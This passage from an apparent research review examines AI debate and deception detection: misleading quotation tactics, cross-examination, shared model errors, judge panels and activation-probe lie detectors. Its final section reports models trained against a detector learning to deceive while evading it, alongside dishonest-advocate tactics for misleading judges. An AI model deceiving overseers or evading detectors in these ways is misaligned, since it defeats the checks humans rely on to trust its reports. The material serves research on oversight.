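Each judge was wrong 7.5 percentage points more often with two checks than with none. The dishonest side's wins with the larger judge rose from six to 30 in the same 318 debates, which is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for the smaller judge is weaker, because its error rate was already high and there were three debates on each question. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. Even if the dishonest side's true win rate were still 5.3%, it would lose all 39 about one time in eight.

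The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from the fact-checker's misleading verdicts on honest claims. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but did not mention whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker answered no, which made the honest side look wrong on a point it had essentially right. About 60% of the judgments that changed from right to wrong followed this pattern.

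About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes happened in another way. The judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side, learned that the text supported it, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case.

This result may be partly specific to the experiment. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checks, so checking could barely raise its accuracy but could lower it a lot. Human judges in the hidden-story experiments made more mistakes and might have gained more from a fact-checker. A better fact-checker would also have misled the judge less often.

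But a partial check can also mislead people. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study trusted GPT-4's wrong answers more after searching online. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a judge who ran only simple tests could mistake faulty programs for correct ones.

Which claims a judge checks may matter more than how many. If a dishonest argument contains ten factual claims and only one is false, a judge who checks two at random has a 20% chance of finding it. An honest opponent who has read the source can point to the false claim, so the judge needs only one check. In the experiment with the fictional continents, the judge chose which claims to check, so it is unclear whether two checks chosen by an opponent would have helped.

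Exact matching avoids the fact-checker's errors of interpretation because the software only compares words. It can still be unfair to an honest advocate, though less so. If the advocate drops a word when copying a genuine sentence, the quotation loses the mark, and a judge who treats every unmarked quotation as a fabrication will count the mistake against the right answer. Software that ignores punctuation and capital letters reduces this problem but does not remove it.

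### What the opponent has to add

When the software finds a match, the judge knows that the source contains those words, but not whether they are true, whether the surrounding text changes their meaning, or whether they are relevant to the question. A dishonest advocate can exploit each of these gaps without writing a false sentence. In the spaceship debate, the advocate for the fuel answer might do so in the following ways.

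| Misleading use of a genuine quotation | Example | What the opponent must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a later correction | The engineer worries about the tanks, but a later page shows that they are full | The later page |
| Cutting a sentence short | The advocate quotes "we are out of fuel" from "if the pump fails again, we are out of fuel" | The rest of the sentence |
| Quoting an unreliable speaker | A mutineer tells the crew that the fuel is gone | Evidence that the mutineer is lying |
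| Exploiting an unclear word | The captain says that "it" is running out, meaning the pilot's air | The conversation before the remark |
| Citing an irrelevant fact | The ship burns extra fuel whenever it turns | A reason why this does not explain the captain's decision |

The opponent can answer the first four with another passage. There may be nothing to quote against the irrelevant fact, so the opponent has to give an argument, and the judge has to follow it without help from the software. The smaller judge in the experiment with the fictional continents failed at this step.

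Human liars use most of these tactics too. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that advocates can influence the judge's other beliefs by how they select and frame claims, even when every claim is accurate and the verdict is correct.

Honest answers are sometimes harder to support with quotations than false ones. If the story never mentions a fuel leak, no single passage shows this, and software can search for the word "leak" but not for every way of describing one. The judge can instead ask the side that says there was a leak to quote the passage where it happens, and count it against that side if it cannot.

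The reliability of the source matters much more outside these experiments. A story settles what happened in a debate about that story, but in a debate about medicine or economics, an advocate can quote an unreliable article word for word and the software will still mark the quotation as genuine. Rahman and colleagues avoided this problem in their debates about COVID-19 by supplying the reference sources themselves. An overseer who lets advocates find their own sources needs a way to judge them or an opponent who can show why one is unreliable.

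The opponent also needs enough room to reply. A misleading fragment may take up 20 characters, while the passage that corrects it could easily exceed the 250 characters of quotation that Michael and colleagues allowed per turn. Showing the judge the whole paragraph around every quotation would reveal where a sentence had been cut short, without using up the opponent's allowance. It would not reveal a correction many pages later. The judge depends on the opponent to notice that, and two copies of the same model may well overlook the same page.

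## Consistency checks and cross-examination

A judge who has no source to consult can still look for contradictions. In the spaceship debate, the advocate for the fuel answer might be inconsistent within one account, saying that the tanks are empty and later that the ship could easily have reached port. The advocate might also contradict an earlier account, naming a different officer when the judge starts a fresh conversation and asks again who discovered the leak. Finally, the account might conflict with outside evidence, for example if the advocate says that nobody inspected the tanks but the story describes an inspection.

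People rely heavily on a story's internal consistency when judging whether it is true. Lawyers use contradictions to discredit witnesses, and in a 2018 study by Jaume Masip and colleagues, 90% of laypeople said they had used consistency to judge a series of written statements. Research on liars offers little support for this approach, but strong support for comparing a story with evidence.

### Why liars' stories hold together

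In 1999, the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall suggested that liars might be more consistent than honest people. Liars know that a contradiction could expose them, so they memorise a story and repeat it. Honest people reconstruct the event from memory each time, losing some details and recovering others.

Their experiments partly supported this idea. In one, people watched a staged violent incident and described it in three interviews over 11 days, either truthfully or to protect the attackers. The researchers found no direct contradictions in either group's statements. Liars repeated and dropped about as many details as honest people did, but added more new ones. In another, pairs of people either had lunch together or pretended they had, and this time the honest people added more new details. Eleven-year-olds who had only imagined a magic show described it more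 consistently than children who had seen one.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The table shows how much more consistent honest people were than liars. The last column gives the best accuracy a judge could achieve from that comparison alone, if half the statements were lies and consistency followed bell curves of equal width in both groups.

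| What the judge compares | Difference in standard deviations | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of one account | 0.22 | 54% |
| Repeated accounts by one person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Accounts by different people telling a shared story | 0.39 | 58% |
| An account and outside evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

The result for a single account is fragile and comes mainly from outright contradictions, which are rare. For repeated accounts, the data are almost ten times as likely if liars and honest people are equally consistent as if they differ. The difference for shared stories could easily be due to chance.

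Questioning people who share a story is the closest human parallel to questioning several copies of an AI model. In an early study, six pairs of people visited a zoo and six pairs made up a visit, and partners who had made it up agreed with each other more. Aldert Vrij and colleagues got the opposite result by asking questions that liars had not prepared for. Partners who had invented a lunch agreed about what they had done in the restaurant, but contradicted each other more than honest partners did on points such as who finished eating first. Copies of a model cannot rehearse together, so they have not jointly prepared for any question.

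*(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* reports that liars trying to outwit an interviewer sometimes keep one kind of consistency but lose another. For example, a liar who changes a story to fit new evidence contradicts the earlier version.

### The strategic use of evidence

Interviewers can force liars into this position by withholding what they know. Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, describes a method called the strategic use of evidence. Suppose a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene of a crime:

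1. The interviewer reads the case file and plans questions about the car.
2. The suspect describes the day freely, and the interviewer does not mention the witness.
3. The interviewer asks whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, whether the suspect drove it that day and where.
4. Only then does the interviewer reveal the witness's report and compare it with the answers.

Innocent suspects usually mention an incriminating fact because they expect the truth to clear them. Guilty suspects tend to leave it out of their initial account and deny it when asked. If guilty suspects hear the evidence first, they can make up a story that fits it.

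Questioning without such a plan does not seem to help. Hartwig had 30 police officers, with an average of almost 22 years' experience, interview mock suspects however they liked. The officers were right 56.7% of the time, exactly as often as when they watched a colleague's recorded interview. In a second experiment, students watched interviews about a staged theft. They were right in about 62% of cases when the interviewer revealed the evidence at the end and 43% when the interviewer began with it. Since 43% is below chance, the gap probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting.

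The best-known test is in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006). Half of 82 police trainees took a three-hour course in the method, which did not cover behavioural cues. Each trainee then read a case file and interviewed one person who was either guilty or innocent of a mock theft.

| Interviewers | Liars caught | Honest suspects believed | Overall accuracy |
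|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 18 of 21 | 17 of 20 | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 11 of 20 | 12 of 21 | 56.1% |

The trained group's d′ was about 2.1, compared with 0.3 for the untrained group, so the course made them much better at telling lies from truth, not just more suspicious. Training in behavioural cues has never produced an effect nearly this large. But the trained group had only 41 interviews, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

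Later research supports the method in general but not always this version of it. The meta-analysis found that liars contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. In another experiment, however, five police officers each interviewed 30 mock suspects, using three methods. They correctly judged 54% of liars and 42% of honest suspects when they held the evidence back until the end, compared with 67% and 74% when they revealed it gradually. It is also unclear why gradual disclosure helps. In an experiment about a stolen book, it separated the two groups mainly because honest suspects' accounts were unusually consistent with the evidence. Liars' accounts were nearly as consistent as those of liars who had heard the evidence first.

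The experiments are also artificial. Most suspects were students whom the researchers had told to lie about a trivial offence, and the evidence against them was accurate. In a real case, a witness may be mistaken, and an honest suspect will then contradict the evidence.

An overseer could use the same approach with an AI agent by asking whether it ran every test, and only then showing it the log. This would catch a false report only if the agent did not expect the overseer to have a log. In a debate about a document that both advocates have read, no evidence is hidden from either advocate. The advocate for the fuel answer knows about the page on the full tanks and can prepare an explanation, but it does not know which part of its argument the opponent will attack.

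### Cross-examining a copy of the debater

Barnes and colleagues designed a form of cross-examination that exploits this. In one of their physics debates, the dishonest expert kept shifting the meaning of "the iceberg". The expert argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg pushes aside more water, so water spills out of the tub. Whether each step holds depends on what "the iceberg" means.

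| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would that make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | No |
| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

Neither meaning makes the whole argument work, but the dishonest expert can defend each step separately. The opponent could try to explain the switch in meaning to the judge, but the explanation took up space and did not work reliably. The judge could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest experts limited to 250 characters were ambiguous too.

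In cross-examination, the opponent questions a copy of the debater as it was when it wrote the phrase. The copy has not seen the later argument, so it cannot fit its answer to that argument. The opponent might ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says the phrase means only the ice, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy includes the air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Each question and answer can be up to 200 characters, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

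The method only forces a dishonest debater to commit to one version of the argument. The opponent still has to find the flaw in that version, so obfuscated arguments remain a problem.

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for any judge to read. The opponent can ask copies of the dishonest debater about any small piece of such a solution, so the dishonest debater must in effect have settled every piece in advance. The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows and can therefore predict its answers.

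Much less evidence comes from people. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the method "seems to help in practice" but reported no accuracy figures. Since nobody can copy a human debater, they asked players to replay a round whenever an answer seemed to depend on what had happened since. They also proposed teams of two but had not tested them. One member would leave the room and later answer the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The other team would win if it could tell which answer came from that person. A reader pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so any team that expected to lose should make the challenge.

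No later experiment with human judges appears to have retested the method. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, neither debater could question a copy of the other, and any consultant a judge questioned could see the whole conversation.

Training might also produce odd behaviour. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with each other but its opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict what it will say. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between teams whose members must all make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They suspect the game has no stable solution.

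Honest debaters are also at risk, because the rules let an opponent ask their copies a question about ten times and quote whichever answer it likes. If the copies give a muddled answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one muddled answer in ten tries is about 40%. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one side was perfectly honest, so a single apparent contradiction could decide the debate.

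### How repeated checks add up

The same trade-off affects any series of checks. Suppose that a false claim has a 70% chance of surviving each check, that an honest claim has a 5% chance of failing each one, and that the judge rejects any claim that fails once. If the checks are independent, then after eight of them

chance that a false claim survives = 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

chance that an honest claim fails at least once = 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

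| Number of checks | False claims accepted | Honest claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 49% | 10% |
| 4 | 24% | 19% |
| 8 | 6% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 56% |

If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, eight checks let through about six of the false claims but also reject 303 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the rejected claims are honest. If the judge instead rejected a claim only after it failed two checks, the eight checks would reject 6% of honest claims but accept 26% of false ones.

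These figures change a great deal when the checks share errors. Suppose that in some fraction of cases all eight checks depend on the same thing, such as a mistaken belief held by every copy of a model. The checks then all pass or fail together, so eight are no more informative than one.

| Share of cases in which the checks pass or fail together | False claims accepted | Honest claims rejected |
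|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 34% |
| One quarter | 22% | 26% |
| Half | 38% | 19% |
| All | 70% | 5% |

When checks share errors, they let more false claims through but reject fewer honest ones. A developer who noticed only that fewer honest claims were failing might conclude that the checks had improved.

More consistency checks cannot expose a false claim that fits everything else the advocate says, because these checks only compare the advocate's statements with one another. Suppose 40% of false claims are perfectly consistent and pass every check, while the rest have a 50% chance of passing each one. On average, 70% of false claims would pass one check and just over 40% would pass eight. Further checks could not bring the average below 40%.

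### Evidence that copies of a model share errors

Language models repeat some of their mistakes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about science and trivia. When a model's main answer was wrong, they generated 15 more answers to the same question. If all 16 had the same meaning, they called the mistake a self-consistent error. Across nine models, the larger ones made far fewer mistakes that varied between answers than the smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These models are now old, but if newer models show the same pattern, consistency checks would become less useful as models improve, because they would miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

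They also tested a detector that measures how much a model's answers vary. On one model's answers to science questions, it scored a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent. The second result is expected, because self-consistent errors by definition do not vary. Detectors that examined the model's internal activity also did worse on these errors, which is more informative.

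A different model may be more useful for cross-checking than another copy of the same model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer on only 9.6%. These were honest mistakes on short factual questions, so the overlap might be higher or lower for models that deliberately defend a false answer.

### What a person would have to guarantee

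Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of checks can justify accepting a model's claim. An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust. In the classical theory the verifier never makes a mistake, but here the verifier is a person who sometimes does. Suppose that a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

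1 − c(1 − q)

Multiplying this figure across the checks gives an upper limit on the chance that the person accepts a false claim, whatever the model says. The checks don't have to be independent, but the figure has to hold on every round, whatever happened before, so shared errors are still a problem. When half of the cases share an error, as in the earlier table, a false claim that has passed seven checks has a 97% chance of passing the eighth, and a judge who still used 70% would be far too confident.

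Each check also gives an honest claim another chance to fail, so a review can be too long as well as too short. Suppose the judge wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of honest ones. With the original figures and independent checks, the first goal requires at least seven checks and the second allows at most four, so no review length meets both. Making each check more reliable can solve this problem. If honest claims failed only 2% of checks, any length from seven to eleven would meet both goals.

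Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference organizer reviewing a timetable that a model claims has no clashes. The organizer lists every requirement, picks one at random and compares it with the original records. Choosing at random prevents the model from steering the organizer towards the correct parts. But if only one of 100 requirements is broken, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. To keep the chance of accepting such a timetable below 5%, an organizer who performs 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 checks. If an opponent could point out the clash, the organizer would need only one.

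Random checks work better when each one covers more of the claim. For example, a person can check a matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate, assuming certain rates of human error, that five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplied the matrices directly. The guaranteed rate of accepting a correct product falls slightly, from 93.8% with direct multiplication to 91.1% with the five tests.

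Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks. Zhang and colleagues tested only language models, and the verifier model asked its own questions instead of following the prescribed checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model. In ordinary sessions on the same questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without change.

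On a harder set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to challenge leading models, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its correct ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood. Haiku could then accept a wrong answer as long as those parts were consistent.

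## Panels of judges, confidence ratings and automated lie detectors

A judge with a mistaken belief may reach the wrong verdict in every debate that a dishonest advocate steers towards that belief. Other judges could outvote that judge if they do not share the belief. An overseer could also discard verdicts that judges are unsure of, or use software to flag likely lies. These methods help only if they add information that the judge lacked.

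### When a majority is better or worse than one judge

Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 0.65. At p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 ≈ 0.35. So voting raises accuracy when each judge is usually right and lowers it when each is usually wrong, and larger panels make both effects stronger.

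| Judges on the panel | Each is right 60% of the time on every question | Each is right 40% of the time on every question | Each is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 51% |

In the last column, the judges share a misconception that affects half of the questions. They are right 60% of the time on average, but a panel of 101 does worse than a single judge because it gets nearly all of the affected questions wrong. If an advocate steered every debate towards the misconception, adding judges would make the advocate more likely to win.

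Majority voting can also strengthen truth bias. The average judge in Bond and DePaulo's review catches 47% of lies and believes 61% of truths. If those rates applied to every statement and the judges erred independently, a panel of 101 judges deciding by majority would believe 99% of truths but catch only 27% of lies. If the panel instead called a statement a lie whenever at least 44 judges did, it would catch about 79% of lies and believe about 80% of truths. Real panels would gain less, because some liars seem honest to nearly everyone.

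### Groups that discuss a statement

Discussion lets judges share what they noticed as well as how they would vote. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* describes experiments that Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley published in 2015, in which individuals and groups of three judged whether speakers in videos were lying. In the first experiment, groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%. Groups caught 63.9% of lies and individuals 51.2%, but groups were only slightly better at recognising truths.

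If half of the statements were lies, these figures imply that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the groups got better at telling lies from truths and did not just become more suspicious. This is a larger gain than most training produces. Pooling alone contributed almost nothing. When Klein and Epley averaged the verdicts of three people who had not spoken to each other, accuracy was 54%.

*Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, reports that other experiments on groups have had mixed results. In two more, groups detected lies better than individuals, but pairs in one experiment and groups of three to six in another had no advantage. The experiment with larger groups used only two speakers, so its result may be specific to them.

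Hamlin and colleagues also tested a procedure that is easier to run because people do not have to meet. Participants judged 16 written holiday stories, read other people's verdicts and reasons, and then judged again. Across all 250 participants, including a control group that saw only summaries of the stories, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. Reading 13 other opinions rather than one made no clear difference. The comparison with the control group did not rule out that part of the gain came from seeing the story a second time. The opinions people read were correct about 70% of the time, so on average people would have done better to adopt one than to weigh it against their own.

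In *Thinking together*, people recognised fake news more accurately after a brief group discussion than after extra time to think alone, so added thinking time does not always explain the benefit of a group.

### Voting after a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested voting and discussion with judges who had read an AI debate about a technology. To test voting, the researchers combined individual judges' answers into groups. With one vote per judge, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

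Most of that rise comes from the debate rather than from pooling, because both figures compare groups before and after they read the debate. Comparing the groups with individual judges after the debate better shows what pooling added. Those judges were right 61.3% of the time, while simple voting was about one point better and weighted voting about four points better. The percentages correspond to 72 groups, so weighted voting got only two more groups right than simple voting, which could easily be luck.

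In another part of the experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Other participants discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Klein and Epley's groups may have benefited from discussion because each member had noticed different things in the video. The judges of a debate have all read the same arguments, and the advocates have already pointed out what matters. If this explanation is right, discussion would help more among judges who know different things, such as a chemist and an accountant. Nobody appears to have tested such panels on AI debates.

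### Why panels of models add so little

Companies often use language models as judges because they are cheap, and a panel of nine takes little more effort to set up than a single judge. But models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how two sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen.

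Kohli measured how far the models' errors coincided. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, a panel of k judges is worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If the nine models' errors had been independent, they would almost never have all been wrong on the same question, but this happened on 51 of 1,000 questions. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Adding more models of this kind would not help much, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Giving the more accurate models more weight closed at most 11% of the gap across the datasets, even when the weights were based on the correct answers.

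Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same measure, depending on the dataset. People also share errors, but apparently fewer than the models do. The comparison may overstate the human advantage, because a majority of human readers defined the correct answer and some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model on a difficult test. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts are worth about 1.04 independent ones. The smallest of these models was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels drawn from different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

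Discussion among models can make shared errors worse, because the models tend to join the majority. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate, voted and then discussed it. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority copies switched to the majority's answer, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

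Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that mixed five models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven identical models. However, the researchers told the models in the mixed panels to play people of different backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from using different models. They also told every judge to hold a true or false belief about the topic, so some of the stubbornness or conformity may reflect how the models followed that instruction.

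### Confidence as a filter

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, an overseer can act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking. The human judges in the October 2026 debate experiment rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of 75 or more and 75.0% of those at 85 or more.

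The stricter cut-off kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. By calculation, about 56% of the discarded ones were correct, so the overseer would have almost no guidance on nearly three-quarters of the questions. The filter's value therefore depends on whether someone can check those questions another way, which may be impossible if the unsure verdicts are mostly about the hardest problems.

Confidence is a much poorer guide in ordinary lie detection. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and accuracy, which is not clearly different from zero. Judges were more confident when they believed a speaker, whether or not the speaker was honest. Giving confident judges more weight in a vote on lies would therefore mostly add to the truth bias. Palo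 Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a later review of adults judging children's statements, did find a small positive correlation.

The two kinds of task may differ because a debate contains evidence that a judge can recognise as strong or weak. For example, a judge who knows when Concorde entered service has good reason to be confident that supersonic airliners existed. But when judges watch a stranger describe a film, they have only an impression, and strong impressions are hardly more reliable than weak ones.

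But confidence can also rise without good evidence. In the same debate experiment, judges who talked to a lone consultant became more confident but no more accurate. Training could make this worse, since an advocate whose reward depended on confident verdicts would learn to make judges confident. An overseer who used the filter would have to keep testing it on questions with known answers, including some that dishonest advocates had argued.

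### How people use an accurate lie detector

Even software that detected lies reliably would have to influence the person making the decision. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* tested whether a detector's verdicts influence people, using an imaginary detector whose accuracy the researchers could choose. Each of 373 people read ten accounts of events such as a car accident, half of them deceptive. Beside each account, a slider showed the detector's verdict, from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth". Participants then gave their own judgment on another slider.

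The detector was right 89% of the time for roughly half of the participants and 54% of the time for the others. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen truth gets a more honest rating than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | AUC of the detector alone | AUC of people who saw its verdicts |
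|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Inaccurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People did much better with the accurate detector than with the inaccurate one, so they were using it, but they would have done even better by copying its verdicts. In the signal detection model, the accurate detector's AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8, and the AUC of 0.76 for people using it corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. Only the detector on its own exceeds 1.55, the d′ at which half of the accusations in the earlier example would be correct.

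Participants disagreed with the accurate detector mainly when it classified an account as a lie. In those cases, they rated the account on average 17 points more credible than the detector did on a 100-point scale. When it classified an account as true, they rated the account only about three points less credible. Their ratings differed most from the detector's when it classified an account as a lie with high confidence.

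The slider could explain part of this pattern, because a verdict near one end leaves more room to disagree. But when the detector's verdict was "truth", the size of people's disagreement did not grow with its confidence, even though confident verdicts left just as much room. The researchers suggest that people presume honesty, dislike accusing someone of lying and overrate their own ability. Participants who thought they were better than the detector did disagree with it more. However, participants faced no consequences for mistakes, and they might have given more weight to a detector they had used for months.

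In an earlier experiment, Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere let people adjust or overrule a lie-detection program that was right 69% of the time, and accuracy fell to chance. In another, by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, people who had asked to see an algorithm's predictions followed its accusations more often than people who were shown the predictions without asking.

An overseer could avoid the problem by relying on the detector alone, but then nobody would notice if it stopped working. A compromise is to require a further check whenever the detector raises an alarm, whatever the judge thinks of it. The judge's reluctance to accuse would then matter less, because an alarm would lead to an investigation rather than a verdict.

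### Language models as judges of human lies

Language models, which could serve as the detector, judge the honesty of human statements about as badly as people do. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, collected 39,200 verdicts from four models on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of statements true, close to the figures for people.

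They also told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the trials gave them passages from research on that theory. The passages made no difference to accuracy. Accuracy varied only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32% with the verifiability approach to 88% with truth-default theory. An overseer could therefore change how often a model accuses people of lying by rewording its instructions, with little effect on how well it separates lies from truths.

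The bias also depends on the material. Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports earlier experiments by David Markowitz and Timothy Levine with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When people described their friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements true. With interviews about cheating, it caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths. Those two rates give a d′ of about 0.21, almost exactly the human average, so the model was as weak as people at telling lies from truths. It caught more lies because it had a much lower threshold for calling a statement a lie.

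### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

When the suspected liar is an AI model, its developer can examine the calculations behind an answer. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that separates the two. A probe uses the activations rather than the tone or wording a judge sees, so in principle its errors could differ from the judge's.

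Early probes performed well on tests similar to the examples researchers had used to fit them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites probes that, on such tests, had an AUC of up to 0.99 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in ten were deceptive, more than 90% of such a probe's alarms would be correct.

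Probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies in a July 2026 contest among 19 teams to build the best detector of AI lies. EleutherAI, a research group that competed, tested five probes and found that each one rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. The organisers' three baseline probes had average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.64. A probe may learn features that merely accompanied lying in its training examples, such as short answers or a playful tone, much as programs trained on human lies learn the quirks of a single dataset.

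EleutherAI had more success with a small model that read only the text. It first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of plain factual claims, which removed the persuasive wording, and judged whether any claim was false or misleading. This method had an average AUC of 0.93, and adding information from inside the suspect model raised it to 0.95. The winning team did slightly better.

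The method worked by checking content rather than looking for signs of lying, so the small model must know enough to recognise a false claim. EleutherAI notes that the contest's lies were mostly checkable factual claims. A long report can mislead through omission or emphasis without making a false claim, and it is unclear how a weaker model could judge such a report from a stronger one. Probes might eventually be more useful in these cases, but these results give little reason to rely on them yet.

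### What happens when training includes the detector

Developers might want to use a lie detector during training to teach models not to lie, but a model could instead learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave tested this on small language models with simulated raters, who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector exposed it. Undetected lies therefore earned the highest reward.

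Some of the trained models became mostly honest, and others deceived in more than 85% of their answers while evading the detector. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector caught more lies, when training gave them less opportunity to try new behaviour, and when training kept them closer to their original, fairly honest behaviour. A detector can therefore make a model more honest even when a model that always evaded it would earn more reward, but it doesn't always do so. The lies in the experiment clearly contradicted facts in the conversation, and detectors would probably catch fewer subtle lies.

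The same problem arises even if a company merely shows the detector's alarms to its human raters. Their ratings then depend partly on the alarms, and the model trains on the ratings. A company trying to help its raters could therefore unintentionally teach its model to evade the detector.
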